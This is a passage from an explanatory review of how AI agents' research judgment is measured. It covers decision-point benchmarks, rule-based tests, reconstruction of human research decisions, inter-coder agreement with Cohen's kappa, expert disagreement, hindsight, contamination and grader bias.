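- **Undecidable questions.** The four models saw the full record, including the outcome, and did not all confirm the label. In one case, a combination of attacks on an image classifier had succeeded on 80% of test images and a one-pixel attack on 43%. The label favored the one-pixel attack because the combination later ran out of time, although the task had mentioned no time limit.

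The filters left 502 questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options in each order, and had to be right both times to score, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, averaged over the two fields.

Pan and colleagues conclude that current models have limited taste, but the models' scores depended on when the deciding evidence appeared. The average model scored 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0% when the evidence came only from substantial later work. More reasoning didn't help. The models may lack foresight, or perhaps nobody could have known the answer at that point, in which case a wrong choice doesn't show poor judgment.

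The labels also depend on how single runs happened to turn out. Suppose direction A succeeds 60% of the time and direction B 40%. Among pairs where exactly one succeeds, A is the winner in

0.6 × 0.6 ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69%

of cases. The other 31% would label the worse direction as better. Two human reviewers agreed with the labels in 170 of 172 clear judgments, but they gave those judgments after seeing the outcomes. Their agreement shows that the labels match what happened, not that the same direction would win again.

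A separate test gives better evidence that the labels are informative. When Pan and colleagues gave a weaker agent the labeled choices as advice on 41 software tasks, its success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0%. These were new runs, so luck in the old ones can't explain the gain. Pan and colleagues didn't repeat this test on research tasks.

The benchmark also contains mostly choices where the better option doesn't sound better, because its filter for trivial questions removed about 60% of the questions that reached it. The 59.7% is therefore not the share of everyday decisions that a model gets right.

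### Rules and human authors as the standard

RD-Bench, the rule-based benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, tests ten of their 24 decision types with 2,000 generated cases. The types include judging whether the evidence is sufficient and deciding when to ask a person. A small model trained on such cases chose the rule's answer 89.4% of the time in a field it hadn't trained on, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without such training, chose it 36.4% of the time. Guessing would score about 30%, given the number of options in each type.

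DeepSeek scored 26% on deciding whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a direction, about what guessing would give, while the trained model scored 96.7%. The rules may therefore be conventions that a model has to learn. The independent check on 60 earlier cases also suggests this. It found 25% agreement, barely above the 23% expected from random answers, though it covered only three decision types. For now, a high score on RD-Bench mainly shows that a model has learned the rules.

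A more natural standard is what human researchers did next. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this from the saved code changes behind NeurIPS papers. A language model grouped these changes into decisions, such as adding a baseline or replacing part of a method. About 4% of the papers had a usable code history, which gave 599 projects and 13,271 decisions.

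Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was then shown the first one to three decisions of a project and asked for the next. A judge model compared its answer with the actual decision, awarding up to two points for changing the same part of the project and up to two for the same kind of action. The average score was between 1.26 and 1.45 out of 4. It rose to between 1.56 and 1.70 when the model also received general lessons drawn from other projects' histories. Lessons drawn only from finished papers helped less, which suggests that the histories contain information about research decisions that papers leave out.

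A project usually has several sensible next steps, so a model can make a good suggestion and still score low here. The record also omits ideas that the authors rejected before writing any code, and 76% of the recorded decisions were still in effect at the end.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' research decisions with those in 152 papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR 2026. At each stage, the agent received what the authors would have had at that point. Its score, from 0 to 1, reflected how many of the authors' choices on a checklist it reproduced. Claude Code scored 0.29 for its best idea per paper, 0.36 for experiment design and 0.65 for writing the paper from given results.

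These scores fit the pattern of weak direction and stronger execution, but there are no human scores to compare them with. Another expert might have chosen different baselines and datasets. In IdeaTaste's comparison of human papers on machine learning systems, only 4% matched another paper's approach, so even a very good researcher might score low on this checklist.

### Turning trajectories into counts

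Trajectory coding means labeling what happens in a run according to fixed categories. A codebook defines each category and gives examples of what does and doesn't count. For "failure to pivot", it might require three experiments in a row without improvement, an alternative the agent knew about, and enough budget left to try it. Without such a rule, coders may disagree about whether the same agent was stubborn or persistent.

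Results can depend heavily on the unit of analysis, which is the thing that gets a label, such as a whole run, an experiment or a single decision. Lim and colleagues found 74 changes of strategy among 3,557 pairs of consecutive experiments, or 2.1%. The share of runs with a change could be as high as 5.5% (74 of 1,338) if each change occurred in a different run.

Coders should work independently and without knowing which model produced a run or how it ended. If they know the outcome, they may see poor judgment wherever the result was poor. Hiding this information is hard because a trajectory often reveals both the model and the outcome.

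Language models can code thousands of runs, but they can also invent evidence. Gong and colleagues therefore required the model to quote the code behind every decision, and discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the record. This catches invented quotations but not misinterpretations, so people still need to code a sample of runs, preferably ones that weren't used to write the codebook.

Suppose two coders read the same 100 runs and decide whether each agent failed to pivot:

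| Invented data | Coder B: failed to pivot | Coder B: did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: failed to pivot | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Coder A: did not | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 45 = 75 runs. But some of that agreement would occur even if they labeled runs at random, each at their usual rate. Both would mark a failure in 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of runs and no failure in 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%, for a total of 51%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

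κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

The coders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With 100 runs, the 95% interval for that proportion is roughly 0.32 to 0.66. Their disagreement also affects the headline failure rate, which is 30% if both coders must judge a run a failure and 55% if one is enough.

Plain agreement is even more misleading for rare behaviors. If both coders mark the same 2 runs, each marks 4 more that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 90, they agree 92% of the time but kappa is only 0.29.

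Kappa measures how much coders agree, so a high kappa doesn't show that their labels are correct. Two copies of the same language model, for example, might agree almost perfectly because they make the same mistakes.

### How often experts agree

TASTE, Anthropic's benchmark of AI safety research proposals, provides the clearest measurement of expert disagreement. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

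To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 53% at first, about the same as tossing a coin. It reached 68% after discussion, but only for judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence:

| Agreement with the other pair | All judgments | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
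| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and confidence alone raised it only slightly. The 68% agreement rate is based on just 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. Some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, which discussion can fix, but others were about whether a technique would work.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best model, scored 60% on them, against an estimated 77% for experts. The expert figure comes from a simulation in which different researchers might score the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

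A simple model shows what this means for any single expert. Suppose each pair of proposals has a better one, and two experts independently pick it with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)²:

- 53% agreement implies that each expert is right about 62% of the time;
- 68% agreement implies 80%;
- 77% agreement implies 87%.

A perfect judge would match the first of these experts only 62% of the time, so a model that scored 62% against that expert might have perfect judgment. A majority vote of three such experts would be correct about 68% of the time, so adding graders improves accuracy only slowly. If the experts share a mistaken belief, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

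One expert's preference between two reasonable proposals is therefore weak evidence. Agreement is higher on pairs with a large score gap, which suggests that large differences in quality are easier to judge. The two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations had basic flaws that an AI referee also found, so one grader per paper was probably enough to establish that they were poor. One grader wouldn't be enough to decide which of two competent agents has better ideas.

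### Hindsight and contamination

Anyone who judges a decision after the project has ended may be swayed by knowing how it turned out. The finished paper rarely records the order in which ideas came or why they changed. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that asking the researchers only partly helps, because people have limited access to their own past reasoning. Even the histories built from code changes aren't free of hindsight, because the model that extracted the decisions was given each paper's title and abstract.

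Forecasts avoid this problem if the agent commits to them before the experiment runs, as Kanke required in rTaste. Decision-point tests only partly avoid it, because the later work is hidden from the model taking the test but still determines the label.

Contamination occurs when a model has already seen the answer in training. It mostly makes models look better than they are, so it casts more doubt on claims of success than on claims of failure. An agent that can't recover a paper's findings has done badly whether or not it saw the paper in training. Shadow evaluations avoid the problem by using unpublished work.

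Another solution is to test a model that finished training before the papers came out. Si and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this reason, but the model was about a year old when their study appeared. Researchers who rely on published papers often have to either test an older model or accept that a newer one may have seen the papers in training.

### Graders who favor their own approach or their own kind

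Rediscovery scores favor the original paper's approach because only the choices made in that paper count. For expert grading, asking several experts with different approaches would help, or having them grade an agent's paper and a human paper without telling them which is which.

Language models used as judges have a similar problem if they favor their own work or that of related models. Bansal and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's forecasts for its own ideas with other models' forecasts for the same ideas. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08), so they found no sign of favoritism. But a numerical forecast leaves less room for favoritism than a grade for originality, so this result doesn't show that LLM judges in general are unbiased.

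In the study by Pan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions and then got the highest score. The four models on the filtering panel came from other systems, which limits the risk of wrong labels. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol may have an advantage on questions it phrased itself, and its small lead over GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of which model has better judgment.

An LLM judge from an unrelated company can also be wrong. LLM judges missed cases where agents ignored evidence in the edited biology datasets, and they may reward ideas that merely read well. In 10 of 26 pairs in a blind comparison by Li and Chen, a judge that saw only the final text rated an untested rewrite above the version the researchers had carried out.

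Detailed checklists seem to match human ratings better than single LLM judges do. Si and colleagues found correlations with human ratings of 0.64 to 0.70 for their checklist scores and 0.50 to 0.64 for single LLM judges. But they checked only 20 examples, so even a correlation of 0.70 has a confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.9. They also chose the checklist's weights to match human ratings, so its correlations would probably be lower on new examples.

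### Missing human baselines and outdated models

A model's score is hard to interpret without a human score on the same test, since 60% could be a good result if people score 55%. TasteVal and TASTE both have human comparisons, though neither includes many people. rTaste has none, so its scores can only be used to compare models with one another.

Many results also describe models that have since been replaced. Newer models answered the research questions in Pan and colleagues' benchmark, but the questions come from runs by models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The choices that older agents found difficult may not be the ones that matter for current agents, which make fewer engineering mistakes and get further into a project.

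How quickly a result becomes outdated depends on what it measures. On TasteVal, the leading models' efficiency has recently doubled about every three months, so a year-old figure for a scored task is nearly useless. Open-ended work has no comparable measured trend, because nobody has tested several generations of models on the same expert-graded questions.

### Which conclusions survive

The claim that agents match strong researchers on some scored tasks holds up well. TasteVal's tasks are secret and scored automatically, so neither contamination nor a grader's preferences can easily explain the result.

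The finding that agents draw conclusions from tests that are too small can also be trusted. Expert graders, studies of agents' papers and direct reading of logs all support it. Checking it doesn't require agreement about taste, because anyone with the data can calculate whether a sample was large enough.

There is good evidence that agents can fail to act on data that contradict what they know. Agents were judged against edits made to the data rather than anyone's opinion. The failure appeared in a model as recent as Opus 5.5, though its exact rate is uncertain.

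Lim and colleagues counted strategy changes by a fixed definition, so the evidence that agents rarely change strategy on their own is strong for the models they tested. The result may not apply to the newest models or to open-ended projects.

Current measurements can't establish that agents generally choose worse research problems than people, though agents may well be worse at this. The comparisons use older models, give people and agents different starting points, or rely on judges who disagree with each other.

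Rankings of models by research taste are even less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on the decision-point questions but near chance on TASTE. Choosing a next step in a coding task and judging a safety proposal may be different abilities, in which case a single ranking would mean little even if the measurements were precise.
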